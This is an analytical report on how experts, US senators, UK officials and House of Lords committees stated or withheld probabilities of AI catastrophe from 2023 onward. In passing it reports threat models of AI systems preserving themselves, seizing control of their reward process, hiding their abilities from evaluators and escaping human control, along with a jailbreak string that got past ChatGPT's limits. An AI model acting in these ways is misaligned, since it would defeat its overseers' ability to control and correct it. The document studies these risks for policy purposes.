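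Stuart Russell, who had testified in July, rejected the question. He called the threat "a decision problem" because people are choosing what will happen, not forecasting it like the weather. But legislators choosing between policies still need some idea of how likely a catastrophe is under each, so his objection counts more against giving a single number than against estimating at all. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, gave about the same range as for other hypothetical and unproven risks, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator.

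Russell also said that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. He named nobody, and there is no published list of answers to check his claim against. Even if he counted correctly, those people may have invested in AI because they already thought it was harmless. Andrew Ng, a participant who runs the investment firm AI Fund, made the opposite accusation in writing. He said that big companies exaggerate the danger to bring in rules that would hold back competitors, non-profits to raise money, and individuals to earn speaking fees. Both men may be right about motives, but that would not show how large the risk is.

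The Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence* reports Schumer's impression that the panel was calmer than the many experts who had warned of the danger. But senators had picked the 17 panelists to represent different views and interests, including those of a trade union federation and a robot maker, so even a full list of their answers would not have shown what AI researchers in general believe.

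### The written statements

Participants were more guarded in their written statements. Of the eleven statements whose contents appear in the table below, only *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* includes a catastrophe estimate, which Ng calculated himself. None of the eleven cites the AI Impacts survey.

The two scientists from leading AI companies discussed how to measure the danger but did not estimate it. Anthropic's Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, argued that AI improves predictably with more computing power and data, and that systems nearly as intelligent as their designers may be hard to control. He conceded that almost everyone who has claimed to be working on one of history's biggest developments has been wrong, and that making AI safe might be easy. OpenAI's Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, wanted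 to move from hypothetical scenarios to "measurements and data-driven predictions of catastrophic risk". He described the team that would make these predictions but did not include any in his statement.

The most detailed measurements concerned biological weapons. *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (2023) described tests that Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, had run on language models since February. His staff wrote several dozen questions covering every stage of making and using a biological weapon, and asked each at least ten times. The models answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time. Gryphon also put more than a dozen questions 10,000 times to versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier, and those versions did significantly worse.

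In a separate experiment with the research organisation RAND, teams planned an attack on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet. The teams with a model planned the operational side significantly better, but not the scientific side. Casagrande called this result preliminary because there were few teams. Anthropic had commissioned the first tests, so they are probably part of the work behind Amodei's July warning about biological attacks. Senators who heard both men therefore shouldn't have counted their accounts as two separate sources.

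Other participants objected to discussing doom at all. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, Casado (2023), a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, complained that people predict the end of humanity with "minimal or no data". He also claimed, without a source, that the AI industry had recently solved the problem of explaining how models reach their conclusions. But Kaplan called understanding the inner workings of these systems "a very difficult problem", and Russell wrote that those workings "remain a mystery".

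Haven (2023), in *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, called hypothetical AI threats "unprovable and unfalsifiable". Haven directs Data & Society, a research institute, and she wanted Congress to deal first with present harms such as racially biased medical treatment. Her criticism applies to a p(doom) with no date or definition, but it applies less well to a forecast like Amodei's, which specified a capability and a year. The only polls she cited were of the American public, to show concern about privacy, health care and treatment at work.

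Balasubramaniyan (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, discussed only deepfakes, which his company Pindrop detects, and used the imitation of Senator Blumenthal's voice from the May hearing as an example. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, condensed his July testimony and again quoted the Statement on AI Risk. He added an estimate that a disinformation campaign like Russia's in 2016, which had cost about $20 million, would now cost closer to $1,000. He took this estimate from evidence that Lyric Jain gave to a House of Lords committee in September.

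*Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) and *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios* (Omaar, 2023) are the two remaining sources in the table.

| Author | Catastrophe estimate | Root source | Argues from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balasubramaniyan | None | – | Deepfake fraud and ways to detect it |
| Bengio | None | – | Unsolved alignment, misuse, concentration of power |
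| Bourgon | None; extinction "most likely" under a condition | – | MIRI's own assessment of alignment |
| Casado | None | – | Benefits of open source, rivalry with China |
| Casagrande | None | – | Tests of models' biological knowledge |
| Haven | None | – | Present harms, polls of the public |
| Kaplan | None | – | Growth in AI performance, Anthropic's safety policy |
| Mądry | None | – | OpenAI's plans for measuring risk |
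| Ng | 1 in 10 million over 100 years | His own calculation | A scenario divided into steps |
| Omaar | None | – | The black hole scare over a particle accelerator |
| Russell | None | – | The difficulty of controlling more capable machines |
| Bell, Cummings, Playter, Titus | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

### Extinction as the "most likely outcome"

Bourgon (2023) made the strongest claim, writing in his statement, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, that human extinction is the most likely outcome if developers build smarter-than-human AI before anyone solves alignment. He gave no percentage and cited no survey.

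He expected AI to outperform people at most cognitive tasks soon, citing "a growing number of AI researchers", whom he didn't name, who thought this increasingly likely within a decade. He argued that progress wouldn't stop at the human level, because machines had quickly passed that level in chess and other tasks that scientists have automated. He also said that developers don't understand the systems they make, because they design a learning process that produces a network whose workings nobody can read. He quoted Hinton on this point, along with Hinton's older remark, from a 2015 *New Yorker* article, that less intelligent things have no good record of controlling more intelligent ones. An AI system could destroy people without hating them, he argued, just as humans have driven many species to extinction because their goals conflicted with those species' interests.

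The step from there to extinction depends on MIRI's judgement that after more than a decade of research, humanity is "nowhere near" solving alignment. Hinton's remarks help explain why control might fail, but they don't show how often it would. Bourgon also varied the strength of his claim. In one heading he wrote that loss of control "will result" from building such AI with anything like current understanding, but in the text he called it the likely outcome.

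"Most likely" doesn't specify a probability either. It would mean more than 50 percent if there were only two possible outcomes, but 40 percent could be enough if the possibilities were extinction, permanent disempowerment and survival. Bourgon's written claim also assumes that developers go ahead before anyone solves alignment, so it isn't a forecast, just as the survey answers that assumed high-level machine intelligence weren't. The claim is therefore compatible with his spoken answer in the double digits, but neither can be calculated from the other.

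He then asked for measures that would make sense across that range, including a registry of advanced chips and an international agreement not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

Bengio wrote that all the academic work he knew of pointed to catastrophic outcomes being "a distinct possibility, not a remote one". He admitted in the same sentence that no one can be fully confident about dangers that nobody has reproduced in a laboratory. He linked to technical papers, policy proposals, official documents and his own writing, but not to any poll of researchers. He also left out his own estimate of around 20 percent, so a senator could have taken "distinct" to mean 5 percent or 50 percent.

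Bengio argues more cautiously than Bourgon and describes more routes to disaster. Somebody might deliberately tell a powerful system to preserve itself. Developers might fail to give it the goals they intended. They had already failed to make safety limits hold, since researchers had found a string of characters that got ChatGPT to answer any question. A system trained with rewards might come to value the reward itself and seize control of the process that supplies it. People might also gradually hand over control, because organisations that let AI make decisions would outcompete those that didn't.

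His one forecast had become vaguer since July, when he put human-level AI a few years to two decades away. He now gave a range of a few years to "a few decades", which he again attributed to Hinton and LeCun as well as himself.

Bengio and Russell both wanted developers to prove that a powerful system is safe before they release it, as drug companies must for medicines, and Bengio would have required the proof before full training. Regulators wouldn't need to agree on the current probability of catastrophe, since a company that couldn't show its system was safe couldn't proceed. They would still have to decide how small a remaining risk to accept, and neither man proposed a limit.

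### Ng's one in ten million

Ng wrote that he saw no plausible path from AI to human extinction. He thought others did because of a bias observed by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in which people asked about the chance of a tsunami picture one and so overestimate the chance. Ng concluded that assessing AI risk needs something better than "appealing to authority and taking the average of people's opinions". This comes close to criticizing the AI Impacts survey, but he didn't name a survey or dispute a particular figure. The bias he described can make a very small risk look larger, but that doesn't mean the risk from AI is very small.

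His alternative was to list the steps that a catastrophe requires, estimate each one and multiply. For an AI takeover that kills everyone within 100 years, he used three:

1. One of the world's top AI systems adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000.
2. Other leading AI systems fail to notice and stop it: less than 1 in 100.
3. The rogue system gains the means to kill every human: less than 1 in 100.

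Multiplying these gives 1 in 10 million. Ng noted that at that rate, this cause would be expected to end humanity in about a billion years.

The calculation has an advantage over a p(doom) because readers can see which step they disagree with. Ng called it hypothetical and admitted that his assumptions were debatable. The result is very sensitive to those assumptions. If each step were ten times as likely, the result would be 1 in 10,000, and if each were about 37 percent likely, the result would be 5 percent, the usual survey median.

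Each step's probability also has to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. If a leading system has acquired a murderous goal without its makers noticing, safeguards have already failed once, and rival systems trained by similar methods may share the fault. Ng supported the second figure by citing society's growing ability to identify AI risks in general, which doesn't address that situation. For the first, he relied on how well 2023's systems understood that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm, although his estimate covers a century.

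The median estimate for loss of control in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 10 percent, is a million times Ng's figure. The survey's estimate also covers severe disempowerment, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Ng and people like Bourgon disagreed mostly about whether current methods would produce systems whose goals conflict with human interests. Bourgon expected that they would, while Ng thought those methods were already working well.

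Ng asked Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy and other agencies to write out realistic scenarios and estimate the probability of each.

### Omaar and the black hole scare

Omaar argued that the fears are uncertain and that the language around them misleads people. She mainly criticized the phrase "God-like AI", which comes from the Financial Times essay by Ian Hogarth that Russell used for his investment figures. She drew a comparison with the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that the press called a "God machine". Some people feared that the collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists had published papers that encouraged the idea, including one that described future colliders as "black hole factories". The collider made no such black hole, and Omaar argued that stopping the research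 would have been a mistake.

One false alarm is weak evidence that another warning is false unless the two dangers work in similar ways, and Omaar mostly compared how people had talked about them. But she didn't dismiss the risk. She wrote that some experts warn about artificial general intelligence and others dismiss the warnings, and that policymakers can't know which group is right, so they have to contend with the possibility.

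She did not dispute any figures. She cited a survey by Sam Clarke and colleagues, but only for its observation that it was no longer clear which AI risk scenarios experts found most plausible. She proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would define artificial general intelligence, develop tests for it and prepare a plan in case somebody built it.

### From the forum to the roadmap

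Schumer's prepared remarks contain no probability. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (Schumer, 2023), he promised a discussion in "concrete and sober terms" and recalled the open letter that had called for a six-month pause in AI development, but the text doesn't include his question about p(doom). *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (Schumer, 2023) lists four points on which he thought everyone could agree. One was that research on alignment is "key to decreasing existential risk", which people could accept whether they put that risk at 1 percent or 50 percent.

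In their May 2024 roadmap, the four hosts, now calling themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, listed "the threat of potential doomsday scenarios" among the risks that had led them to work together. They gave no probability for such scenarios, either there or in the entry for the December meeting, which they renamed "Safeguarding Against AI Risks".

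## The UK government's risk papers of October 2023

About six weeks before Schumer asked his guests for a p(doom), the UK government published a set of papers on the risks of AI. They were background for the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting it hosted at Bletchley Park the following week. Two of the papers address how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. Officials wrote in both that many experts consider this very unlikely, but they didn't give a number.

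The main paper is *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper on the most capable general-purpose models, which the government calls frontier AI. Its first annex is the Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). The Office, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, reviewed the literature and consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. Neither paper is a statement of government policy.

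Some of the people who helped had well-known views on the question. The Office thanks Hinton and Legg, and Bengio and Christiano commented on the discussion paper as members of its review panel. Bengio and Christiano each gave a figure of about 20 percent in 2023, though for different outcomes. Neither figure appears in the papers, and Bengio did not include his in his July testimony either.

### Surveys as a guide to dates

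The Government Office for Science calls quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" in paragraph 20 of Annex A. Forecasters have to make assumptions about the future, and they often come from a narrow range of specialisms and misjudge how fast technology will advance. They may also overlook the effects of new laws, public acceptance or combinations of AI systems.

Paragraph 21 is about surveys on when AI might develop particular abilities. Its seven notes cite six works, including the 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts surveys and a 2019 survey that is cited twice. The Office warns that such surveys are hard to compare because their questions and definitions differ, and that they can suffer from small samples, poor design and selection bias. It supports this with computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's fact check of the claim that half of AI researchers see a "10% chance AI will kill us all".

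That title is the only place in Annex A where a survey figure on extinction appears, and it occurs twice in the reference list but never in the text. It is also an imperfect fit for the paragraph, because the Office was discussing surveys about dates, while Mitchell was checking a claim about extinction.

Despite its warnings, the Office used survey results on when human-level AI might arrive. It wrote in paragraph 33 that surveys from 2011 to 2022 give an even chance of arrival by some year between 2040 and 2068. The sentence has no note, but the survey years match the works in paragraph 21, excluding the oldest, from 1973.

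The same people answered the 2022 AI Impacts survey's questions on both subjects, so selection bias could distort the dates as well as the extinction medians. Sample size is a better reason to treat the two differently, because only 162 people answered the question about losing control of AI. The Office gave no reason for omitting the extinction results. It discusses the surveys in a chapter on future capabilities, and may simply have thought of them as evidence on that subject and not returned to them when it reached existential risk.

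The Office also reported its own experts' estimates of when the first artificial general intelligence would arrive, which ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. It stated in a note that these experts weren't a representative sample. It published no similar range for their views on existential risk.

In the discussion paper, the UK government wrote that the median respondent in some surveys of machine learning researchers gave human-level AI a more than 10 percent chance of arriving by 2035. The claim is based on three surveys, which had 406, 296 and 734 respondents according to a note in the paper. The last is the 2022 AI Impacts survey, though AI Impacts reports 738 responses. The government acknowledged in the note that critics had objected to that survey's 17 percent response rate.

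This 10 percent concerns whether a technology will exist by a certain year. It is easy to confuse with the 10 percent median for losing control of that technology, which comes from the same 2022 AI Impacts survey of researchers.

### "Insufficient evidence to rule out"

Paragraphs 86 to 88 of Annex A cover existential risk, which the Government Office for Science defines as a risk of human extinction or societal collapse. The office set no time limit. It wrote that there is "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from highly capable future systems that are misaligned or inadequately controlled. It added that many experts see the risk as having a "very low likelihood" and only a few plausible ways of coming about.

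In *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, the note numbers in the text from about 80 to 119 are one higher than the matching entries in the reference list, so the notes to these paragraphs lead to the wrong sources. Note 119, for example, follows a sentence about measures that let people shut AI systems down, but entry 119 is a paper on improving translations with GPT-4. The Office plainly meant entry 118, *The Off-Switch Game*. The error was already in the PDF the Office issued in October 2023. The notes on surveys come before the shift and are correct.

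| Claim in paragraphs 86 to 88 | Sources, matched by content |
|---|---|
| People have called for governments to make the risk a global priority | Statement on AI Risk; a CNN item about an AI "godfather"; Mitchell's fact check; experts' reactions to the statement |
| The evidence is insufficient to rule out an existential threat | None |
| Many experts consider the likelihood very low | None |
| Others worry that the scenarios are hard to test and distract from nearer risks | *AI Causes Real Harm*, an article in Scientific American |
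| What an AI system would need in order to pose the threat | None |

The claim that nobody can rule out the threat needs little support. The Office inferred it from the difficulty of predicting how AI will develop, and the inference is sound. But it would be equally sound if the chance were 1 in 10 million or 1 in 2, so a minister can learn very little from it about the size of the risk.

The claim about many experts needs a source more, because it concerns the size of the risk. The Office may have been describing people it consulted, but it didn't say how many of them held this view or what it had asked them. It could have taken a count from the 2022 AI Impacts survey, which it had already listed. A quarter of those respondents put the chance of an extremely bad effect at zero, which supports the Office's sentence. But 48 percent put it at 10 percent or more, so "many experts consider the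 likelihood substantial" would have been just as accurate.

In paragraph 88, the Office wrote that to cause a catastrophe, an AI system would need some control over something as important as weapons or finance, and the ability to manipulate it while defeating people's countermeasures. The executive summary also lists the ability to avoid being switched off as a requirement.

The body of the annex describes three possible routes to catastrophe, and that condition applies to only one of them, in which a highly capable system pursues its goals in a way that harms people. In the second, one company's model comes to control several key systems, which then fail. In the third, people gradually hand critical systems over to AI until they depend on it too much to switch it off, so it doesn't need to resist them. The summary therefore makes an existential catastrophe sound harder to bring about than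 the full text does.

The Government Office for Science handled uncertainty about the future mainly through five scenarios for 2030. It gave them no probabilities and stressed that they weren't predictions, as it did for a later set, *AI Scenarios 2030*. It left largely benign futures out of the 2023 set because it wanted policymakers to test their plans under difficult conditions. The scenario closest to an existential catastrophe ends with a company releasing what seems to be artificial general intelligence, while evaluators can't tell whether it is hiding what it can do. Officials can use scenarios like this without agreeing on a p(doom), but they can't use them to estimate how likely any of the events are.

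### Does "highly unlikely" mean 10 to 20 percent?

In the executive summary, the Government Office for Science reworded the experts' opinion to say that many consider an existential threat "highly unlikely". The annex includes, near its end, a probability yardstick from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for UK intelligence analysts. The yardstick gives analysts a common numerical meaning for words such as "likely". The last column of the table shows where some of the catastrophe estimates from earlier sections would fall on the yardstick.

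| Phrase | Range | Estimates in that range |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Ng's 1 in 10 million; the 2022 and 2023 survey medians of 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Hinton's 10 to 20%; Bengio's figure of about 20%; the survey medians of 10% for loss of control |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Amodei's 25% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Christiano's 46% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | – |
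| Highly likely | 80–90% | – |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | – |

On the yardstick, "highly unlikely" covers the same range as Hinton's best-known estimate. If the yardstick applies to the sentence in the summary, the experts whom the Office presented as unworried gave the same odds as Hinton, who is one of the people most worried about AI.

There is some reason to think that the yardstick applies to the paper's wording. The Office presumably had a reason for printing it, and seems to have chosen its phrases for several forecasts. The Office wrote that frontier models are "almost certain" to become more capable over the next few years, given enough data, computing power, money and skills, and that a few companies are "highly likely" to be the ones developing them.

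The evidence against is stronger. The annex doesn't explain the yardstick or specify which sentences it covers. The sentence about existential risk reports other people's opinions, and there is no sign that they had the yardstick in mind. In paragraph 87 the Office described the same opinion as "very low likelihood", which isn't a yardstick phrase and would suit "remote chance" at least as well. The Office also used yardstick words in their everyday sense. When it wrote that the debate over existential risk is "unlikely to be resolved soon", it surely didn't mean that there was a 25 to 35 percent chance of resolving it soon.

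Annex A therefore can't be cited as putting the risk at 10 to 20 percent, or as support for Hinton's estimate. The two ranges most likely match by coincidence. Even if the yardstick did apply, the result would not be directly comparable with some of the estimates in the table, because the Office's definition of existential risk includes societal collapse and those estimates leave it out.

The yardstick is also too coarse for this subject. Ng's estimate and the 5 percent survey median both count as a "remote chance", although the median is 500,000 times higher. Such a difference hardly matters for most intelligence questions, but it would matter to a government deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction.

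### Loss of control in the discussion paper

The UK government's discussion paper discussed the most extreme risks under the heading "Loss of control". It described two ways people could lose control, which could reinforce each other. People might gradually hand over so many decisions to AI systems that taking control back becomes too difficult, or AI systems might act to gain influence.

The passage contains no catastrophe estimate. The UK government wrote that many experts think the likelihood is very low, while many others think that losing control is a real possibility and could be permanent and catastrophic. Its only source for the first group is *AI Causes Real Harm*, which the Office also cited in Annex A. Two people wrote that article, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, and their views alone can't show what many experts think. Its full title is also about what deserves attention rather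 than how likely extinction is.

The government named Hinton and Bengio as worried experts but gave neither man's estimate. It also cited the Statement on AI Risk, which more than 100 professors of AI had signed, so the government had better evidence for this group than for the first group.

Two other notes refer to the July hearing or its witnesses. One cites Bengio's Senate testimony, among other sources, on the danger that somebody might give an AI system the goal of preserving itself. The other cites an article about Russell for the claim that some researchers expect a loss of control by default if AI development continues as it is.

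In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which the notes cite, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent. He later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. The government cited him on why AI systems with unintended goals might try to reduce human control, but left out his figures.

The numbers in the passage and its notes mostly concern people's behaviour today. In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, 43 percent of people who used generative AI wrongly believed that its answers were always factually correct. In an online study, 1,500 participants wrote about a topic with the help of a language model that favoured one side, and afterwards they were considerably more likely to agree with that side. Americans reported nearly 70,000 romance scams in 2022, with losses of more than $1 billion. These results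 make it more plausible that people would trust AI too much or be manipulated by it, but they don't show how likely this is to lead to a permanent loss of control.

The two papers also share some text. In both, officials wrote that AI systems must be "given or gain some control over systems with significant impacts" before they could cause a catastrophe. One team probably borrowed from the other, or both worked from the same draft. The papers' agreement that many experts consider the likelihood of catastrophe very low therefore isn't independent support for that claim.

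The UK government concluded that these risks need more research "regardless of likelihood". That is reasonable because research is cheap and can be worthwhile even if the danger is small. It would be a weaker argument for expensive restrictions, which the summit paper didn't propose, because a government has to weigh their cost against the harm they are expected to prevent.

### How the press retold the papers

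Two news reports from the time misattributed the experts' opinion, though neither turned it into a percentage. The Irish news site The Journal, in *Insufficient evidence to rule out threat to humanity from AI*, quoted the phrase about "very low likelihood" correctly, but it described the Office's paper as "based on sources including UK intelligence" and mixed in material from the main discussion paper.

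The government's own announcement, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, probably contributed to this. It presents the papers as one report in three parts and mentions intelligence assessments only in connection with the part on generative AI, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*. The Office thanks officials from GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, among many others, but it describes its evidence as consultation with experts and desk research. The Journal's version makes an unsourced remark about "many experts" sound like an intelligence judgement, which is the kind of statement the yardstick is meant for.

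In *No10*, the London business newspaper City AM reported that experts "in the Government Office for Science" maintained that an existential threat was highly unlikely. The Office had attributed that view to many experts in general and hadn't endorsed it. The headline attributed the other half of the passage, that nobody can rule out the threat, to the prime minister's office, although the article later noted that the research wasn't government policy. A reader would have concluded that the prime minister's office was worried but its scientists were not.

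City AM also blurred the scenarios. It reported that under "more positive modelling" AI might give people shorter working hours, advanced personal assistants and help with major health problems, but all three details come from the scenario in which evaluators fear that a new system could escape human control. The headline of DailyAI's *UK report lists potential AI risks and doomsday scenarios* (2023) made the scenarios sound worse than they are. None of the Office's five scenarios ends in human extinction, and in one of them AI disappoints its investors.

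## UK parliamentary inquiries from 2023 to 2026

In February 2024 a House of Lords committee concluded that AI was not likely to cause a catastrophe within three years, though nobody could rule one out, and that fears that AI threatened human existence were "exaggerated". The committee gave no percentage for either risk. The only survey figure in its discussion of existential risk was a forecast of when human-level AI might arrive.

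Several parliamentary committees have reported on AI since 2023, including the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in 2023 and 2024 and the Joint Committee on Human Rights in September 2026. *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, discusses catastrophic and existential risk under separate headings and footnotes most of its claims, so readers can trace the basis for its conclusions. The committee heard 41 expert witnesses and reviewed over 900 pages of written evidence, with advice from Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford. It named the Commons committee's interim report as an example of existing work it wanted to build on, not repeat.

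The inquiry concerned large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. It covered what needed to happen over the next one to three years, according to its UK Parliament web page, *Large language models*. Most of the dates for human-level AI that Bengio and Russell had discussed in the US Senate were later than that.

### What the committee meant by a catastrophe

The committee took its scale from the National Risk Register, the government's public list of serious risks to the country. The scale has five levels, from "minor" to "catastrophic". A catastrophic event causes more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or economic damage in the tens of billions of pounds. The committee treated existential risk, a threat to human life worldwide, as a separate category.

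The Lords threshold for a catastrophe is far lower than the one behind most of the figures that officials quote. The 2026 Delphi study defined "catastrophic" loosely, but its example was still more than a million deaths. A catastrophe by the Lords definition could kill a thousandth as many people, so the claim that the Lords think an AI catastrophe is unlikely does not rebut a survey's median estimate of extinction risk.

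The committee also changed its definition of catastrophe slightly between the body of the chapter and the conclusion. The body joins deaths, casualties and financial damage with "and/or", so a cyberattack that cost £15 billion and killed nobody would count. The conclusion refers to thousands of deaths "and" tens of billions in damage, so the committee's finding that catastrophes are not likely doesn't clearly cover purely financial ones.

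The committee described three plausible routes to a catastrophe. In the first, a model helps somebody make and release a biological or chemical agent. The committee relied on a preprint by Kevin Esvelt and colleagues describing the experiment with students that Russell and Bengio had already cited to US senators. In the second, AI agents carry out advanced cyberattacks with little human direction. Research from 2023 suggested that such agents didn't yet exist, although developers were making progress on the component parts. In the third, a model connected to the water, gas or electricity supply suddenly fails. The committee gave no probability for any of these routes.

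For smaller dangers, the committee could use recorded figures. It noted that terrorism killed 93 people in England and Wales between April 2003 and March 2021, and that a 2017 cyberattack affected 30 percent of NHS trusts and cost £92 million. It expected the most immediate risks from language models to range from minor to moderate on the register's scale.

### The dates and probabilities, and where they came from

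The table gives the main statements about likelihood, timing and scale in the two passages, with the evidence in the footnotes.

| Statement | Paragraph | Evidence in the footnote |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes "less likely" within three years | 131 | Oral evidence from two professors; submissions from the Royal Academy of Engineering, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and the UK science department |
| No agreed warning indicators for a catastrophe | 135 | Oral evidence from the Government Chief Scientific Adviser |
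| 2 to 5 billion deaths in a nuclear war between superpowers | 150 | Three sources on nuclear war |
| More than 7 billion deaths in a biological extinction event | 150 | A 2017 journal article on biosecurity |
| AI's missing abilities might take no more than 20 years | 152 | Oral evidence from Russell |
| 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2035 | 153 | UK government discussion paper |
| "Remote chance" of an existential catastrophe | 154 | None |
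| Almost certainly not within three years, and highly likely not within ten | 154 | None |

The death tolls in paragraph 150 come from research on nuclear war and pandemics. The committee included them because people have compared AI with those dangers, and it cited the Statement on AI Risk for this comparison. The tolls show how bad an extinction-level event would be, but not how likely AI is to cause one.

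The judgement about catastrophes within three years has the longest footnote, but the evidence cited there is weaker than the footnote's length suggests. Three of the five submissions came from companies that build the models, and the committee had warned at the start of the chapter that some organisations may have an interest in emphasising or downplaying risk. The oral evidence consists of questions 22 and 23 from a session on 19 September 2023, published in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). Those questions concern extinction and superintelligent machines, and nobody discusses the chance of an event that kills a thousand people by 2026. The wording also became firmer, from "less likely" in the evidence to "not likely" in the conclusion.

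The committee's account of warning signs makes the three-year judgement harder to defend. Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told members that scientists understand the warning signs of a pandemic well but have not spelled out any for the more catastrophic AI risks. If nobody knows which signs would come before a catastrophe, their absence is poor evidence that none is coming. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot". It asked the government's AI Safety Institute to publish, as an immediate priority, an assessment of how a catastrophe might develop and what the warning signs would be. It also called for mandatory safety tests on the riskiest models, and neither request depended on a probability estimate.

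Russell told the committee that the limit for nuclear reactors is one failure in 10 million years, a figure he had already quoted in Washington. Members reported his point that AI developers can't demonstrate anything similar but left out the figure.

### A survey figure at second hand

In paragraph 153, the committee wrote that "industry respondents" in some surveys gave a 10 percent chance of human-level intelligence by 2035. It cited the UK Government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, published for the Bletchley summit. That paper based the claim on three surveys, including the 2022 AI Impacts survey, so the committee was reporting the survey results second-hand.

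The committee changed the officials' claim. Officials had written about published machine learning researchers, many of whom work at universities, but the committee described them as people from industry. It also omitted that officials were reporting the median respondent's view and had warned that the surveys had attracted criticism. The government had added a note in the surveys' favour, reporting that the teams behind the two older surveys had looked for signs that respondents were unrepresentative and found no significant ones. The committee left this out too.

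The most important change was from "greater than 10%" to "10 per cent". The original figure is a minimum for the chance of human-level AI by 2035, so it puts no upper limit on the risk of catastrophe. If the chance were exactly 10 percent, and only human-level AI could cause an existential catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe by then could be no higher than 10 percent, and it would be just 0.5 percent if one in twenty such futures ended badly. That would support the committee's conclusion in the next paragraph, which begins "This indicates", that an existential catastrophe is highly unlikely within a decade.

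The other half of the sentence also has less support than it appears to. The committee wrote that "others" think such developments unlikely and aren't concerned, which suggests a second group of surveys. The UK Government had attributed this view to "many, if not most, other researchers", citing one survey of language-processing researchers and one article by Gary Marcus, who had testified alongside Altman.

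The passage contains no survey figure on extinction, although the 2022 AI Impacts survey had also asked about that. The committee did not cite any submission for a survey result on catastrophic or existential risk, but it did use numbers from written evidence on other subjects. Epoch, a research group that studies AI trends, estimated that developing a leading model could cost between $600 million and $3 billion over the next three years, and forecast that developers would run out of high-quality public data in the same period. The committee cited submissions on existential risk for their opinions. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, for example, wrote that current abilities were "meaningfully different" from those an existential threat would require.

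### "Remote chance" and "highly likely"

The committee described the likelihood of an existential catastrophe in phrases that match the UK government's probability yardstick, printed in Annex A. It wrote of a "non-zero likelihood (remote chance)" overall. It considered it "almost certain" that no such catastrophe would occur within three years and "highly likely" that none would within a decade. Elsewhere it described sudden leaps in AI capabilities as a "realistic possibility", another yardstick phrase.

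These phrases contradict each other when converted into numbers. On the yardstick, a "remote chance" is at most 5 percent and "highly likely" means 80 to 90 percent. If it is highly likely that no existential catastrophe will happen within a decade, the chance that one will is 10 to 20 percent. But the chance of a catastrophe within a decade can't be greater than the chance of one ever happening, which is at most 5 percent if that chance is remote.

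The committee presumably meant only that the risk is small and that it was less sure about 2034 than about 2027. A civil servant who has learned the yardstick could read the same sentence as giving a figure of 10 to 20 percent or one below 5 percent, but the sentence is not a sound source for either.

### How the fears became "exaggerated"

The word "exaggerated" comes from the executive summary, but the committee was more cautious in its seven paragraphs on existential risk. It called the danger "highly disputed", noted that systems capable of posing it did not yet exist, and found no consensus about its long-term likelihood. It hoped concern would decline as understanding grew, and accepted that the government has a duty to monitor every possibility. The committee had not measured how large the risk is or how large people believe it to be, and calling the risk exaggerated requires some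 idea of both.

The committee's two main witnesses on the subject disagreed less than the word suggests. Phil Blunsom, a professor at Oxford and chief scientist of Cohere, which sells language models, said he saw no strong existential risk from them. The committee quoted him but left out the rest of his sentence, in which he said the risk didn't call for a national response on the scale of those to nuclear proliferation and climate change. His opinion was about priorities as well as likelihood, and it covered only language models.

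Russell said he wouldn't completely disagree with Blunsom about the models of the time. He thought language models were "a piece of the puzzle" and that the largest missing piece was the ability to make long-term plans in the real world. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, can look 60 to 80 moves ahead. But a robot has to send a command to its motors every thousandth of a second, so that many steps would cover less than a tenth of a second. People manage because they plan in layers, deciding first to attend a meeting at the House of Lords and only later which foot to move. Russell said that nobody really knew how to make machines plan this way, and that a machine that could do it would be both far more useful and far more dangerous.

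He then said that some of his colleagues thought there might be as little as five years to work out what to do. He was more conservative, but couldn't say with any certainty that it would take more than 20. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee quoted the 20 and omitted the five. The shorter period would have ended in 2028, well inside the decade for which members were fairly confident that all would be well. The five-year figure was only a second-hand opinion, and it referred to time to prepare rather than time until a disaster, but omitting it made the evidence look less alarming than it was.

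Russell also warned that AI systems, which talk to hundreds of millions of people, might gradually make Western countries and China more hostile to each other until a nuclear war began without anyone knowing why. This would not require a single superintelligent machine. Lord Griffiths of Burry Port, a member of the committee, replied that this had "frightened the life out of" him. The scenario doesn't appear in the passage on existential risk, where members mentioned nuclear strategy only as an area where people might come to rely on AI's assessments.

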